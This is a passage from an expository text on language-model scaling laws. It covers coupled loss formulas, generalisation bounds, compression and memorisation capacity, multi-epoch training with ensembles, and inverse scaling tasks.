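N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D together. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which was smaller than DeepMind's earlier Gopher but used about as much computation, and it did better. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

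Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this formula goes wrong when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the standard law. On their own grid of 134 training runs, they found k ≈ 0.31. The new formula predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit with an average error of 0.39%, compared with 0.83% for the standard law. The table applies their rounded coefficients for both formulas to models each trained on 100 billion tokens.

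| Parameters | Size term (standard law) | Data term (standard law) | Loss (standard law) | Loss (coupled law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 0.44 | 0.28 | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| 4 billion | 0.27 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.28 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

The formulas give fairly similar predictions here but differ on how much more data helps. Under the standard law, tripling the number of tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.08 at every model size. Under the coupled law, it lowers the loss by 0.05 for the smallest model and by 0.12 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models gain more from the same extra text. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found support for such an interaction between model size and data in a separate set of runs.

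The floor is much less certain than the curve. For the same runs, the floor E is 1.75 in the standard formula and 1.14 in the coupled one. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their models is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a constant floor from a term that is still slowly falling. For models of program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a floor of 0.22 with the standard formula and zero with another formula that fits better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the standard formula fits relatively poorly even on Hoffmann and colleagues' own 245 runs.

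A good fit is also little evidence of why the size term shrinks as models grow. It could shrink because larger models can run longer computations, store more facts, train more easily or vary less from one random start to the next. The looped and mixture-of-experts models discussed earlier separate the first two possibilities better than any curve does. Both formulas also assume that extra parameters never make a model worse, so they cannot describe overfitting.

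### A lower loss and a smaller gap

Suppose a small model has a training loss of 2.40 and a test loss of 2.41, while a larger one has 2.20 and 2.22. The larger model predicts new text better because it fits the training text better, even though its gap between training and test loss is twice as wide. Theories of overfitting concern this gap, which is usually tiny when a model is trained on each piece of text only once.

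Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked why the gap stays small as models grow. If it shrank more slowly than the training loss, it would eventually make up most of the loss that can still be removed. They studied models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio under the standard scaling law. Their guarantee uses the idea behind the compression bounds described earlier, adapted to tokens that depend on one another. With high probability,

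test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Quantisation means storing each parameter in only a few bits, written here as b. V is the number of different tokens, and C is the model's compressed size per training token, approximately (N/D) × b × ln 2. With four bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.14. The values below are for a model with a billion parameters and 50,000 different tokens. The third value uses the researchers' fitted trend, and the last is their own rough figure.

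| Term | What it allows for | Value (nats) | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ln V | compressed size, times the loss of a random guess | 1.50 | constant |
| √(2C) | smoothing the predictions, so that no single token can have an unlimited loss | 0.53 | constant |
| Σ√C | variation in the loss from token to token | 0.14 | falls |
| Quantisation gap | accuracy lost by rounding the parameters | 0.1 | falls |

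The total is about 2.3 nats, which is more than the training loss and far above the real gap. The two terms that improve with scale are also the smallest. Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it did not quantise properly. The bound fell with model size, as did the training loss. It applies only to the smoothed and quantised model, and only to fresh draws of the next token after the *training* contexts, so it doesn't show that the model will perform well on entirely new documents.

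Their second argument replaces the number of parameters with the information a model has absorbed. They estimated this by adding up, over all training tokens, how much higher the loss was when the model first processed the token than at the end of training. If the loss follows the standard law, this total grows like D^(1−β). With β = 0.37, ten times as much text gives 4.3 times as much information, so the amount per token falls by more than half. The gap should then shrink with scale. But Finzi and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't explain why the loss curve has this shape.

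### Shorter codes for larger models

That estimate was not a working compression method. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, designed one whose output does not grow with the number of parameters. It compresses a "student" model with the help of a "teacher" that trains on real text:

1. The student generates many candidate texts, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
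2. The teacher picks one of them, by a rule that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only which candidate it picked. This takes few bits when student and teacher nearly agree.
4. The student trains on the chosen text, and the process repeats.

Someone who has the starting network and the list of choices can rerun the training and rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a description of the trained model. Qiu and colleagues calculated the list's length without carrying out the search, which would take far too long.

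For a given loss, larger models had shorter descriptions, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. This is the most direct evidence so far that larger networks can be simpler as measured by description length, and it goes beyond the measurements of smoothness. But it has three limits.

The comparison is between models with the same loss. A larger model reaches that loss after less training, so its list of choices is shorter. The shorter code therefore partly reflects the fact that larger models learn more from each token. If each model instead trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the larger one has the longer description, though the description's length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

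Decoding a larger model's description also takes more computation, because it involves rerunning the training. Qiu and colleagues think this explains part of the result, and that small models might compress further if larger ones helped to encode their training data. But computation used to rerun training isn't evidence that the finished model runs a slow and simple algorithm on each input, which is an assumption of the argument from size.

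The third limit is that averaging models also shortens the code. Ensembles of up to eight models, each with 77 million parameters, needed fewer bits than a single model to reach the same loss. A single list of choices describes all the members of an ensemble, because they train on the same generated text and differ only in their random starts. We therefore cannot use shorter codes to determine whether size helps through simplicity or through averaging.

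### How much a model can memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small Transformers store by training them on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated the bits memorised as the information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained model. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 sequences.

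Across models of up to about 20 million parameters, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Estimates from other settings are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter when a model sees each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of Transformers and found only 0.78. Capacity grew about linearly with size in each of these families, which seems a safer finding than any particular number of bits per parameter. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to a model the size of Chinchilla means extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

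With real text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached a model's capacity, and fell once the information exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. On this account, a shortage of room encourages generalisation. This is compatible with the argument that larger models generalise better because they have more room, since a model with far more text than it can store still needs room for the general patterns. But the account does not explain why test error falls again when a network becomes much larger than its dataset requires.

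Larger models also memorise faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that they need fewer presentations of a random sequence to learn it, and that large enough models need only one. A preference for simplicity cannot explain this, because a random sequence has no simple rule behind it. Some of the advantage of large models on ordinary text may likewise come from learning faster whatever the material, which favours the explanation that they are easier to train.

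### Training repeatedly on scarce text

When text is scarce, developers train on it for many epochs, which brings language models closer to the conditions of double descent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each size. With the best weight decay, which rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, loss fell steadily as models grew. It followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

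They then compared the lowest loss that each approach could reach. All the values except the first are extrapolations from fitted curves.

| Approach | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Single model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Single model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

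An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beats the estimated limit for a single model. The best members for a large ensemble trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single models, so each overfitted more on its own. Averaging evidently removes much of the harm from overfitting. Size still adds a benefit beyond averaging, since larger members lower the ensemble's limit from 3.27 to 3.17.

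A further experiment tested whether small models lack the capacity for a better solution. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32. The researchers mixed text generated by this ensemble with the original text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. A network of that size can therefore represent a function with a lower loss than the estimated limit for single models of any size, but training on the scarce original text alone did not find it. Peleg and Hein's narrow image network showed the same pattern. For this gain at least, the difficulty was in finding the function, and the extra algorithms of a larger network were not needed.

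*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) studied the same situation without weight decay, on 100 million tokens. Averaging four models with 85 million parameters each gave a loss 0.16 nats lower than that of a single model with twice the width and the same total number of parameters. In a separate test with 20 models, the part of the loss that averaging can remove fell roughly as one over the number of models, as the theory of variance predicts. This part also grew about tenfold over 40 epochs, which explains why averaging helps most late in training.

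Larger models overfitted sooner in these experiments. The best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model (11 million parameters) to 6 for the largest (680 million). When Yang and colleagues stopped training each model at its best epoch, the larger ones still generally had a slightly lower loss. According to their fit, using ten times as many parameters reduced the loss above the floor by 5%, while using ten times as much text reduced it by about 32%.

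Strong weight decay pushes a model towards small parameters, which helps when the main danger is memorising repeated text but hurts when the training text is always new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) confirms that it greatly improves training on repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut its measure of overfitting by about 70%, but increased the loss of models that saw their text only once.

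### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A lower loss on text doesn't guarantee better answers to every question. In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger language models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called hindsight neglect, in which the model must say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a player had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happened to win. The right answer is no, because the expected result was a loss of $88. But in the worked examples before the question, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could also get them right by checking whether the player won. Models trained with up to around 10²² operations scored about as well as guessing, and those trained with more scored worse than guessing.

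The usual explanation is that such tasks contain a distractor, a wrong answer that is more probable as a continuation of the text. A larger model is better at picking up the misleading pattern, so it gives the wrong answer more consistently. In the hindsight neglect task, the misleading rule is also the simpler one, so the task is a small counterexample to the premise that simpler fits predict better. It is also relevant to the transfer claim, because the final question breaks a pattern that held in all the examples.

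Some of these declines did not last. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. But inverse scaling has appeared elsewhere in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined open models of up to 405 billion parameters and found 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The study selected these problems because they showed the effect, which partly explains the size of the difference. They made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark.

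For models that take both images and text, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that larger versions did worse on a minority of tasks, many of them about visual perception or spatial relations across several images. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller model's typical advantage disappeared, and the larger one recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. Since the same parameters gave the right answer with more computation, many of its errors did not come from a lack of ability. The larger model still did clearly worse in 96 of the 375 comparisons. The study covers only models with public weights, and it could not rule out that the larger ones had seen different training data, so size may not be the cause in every case.
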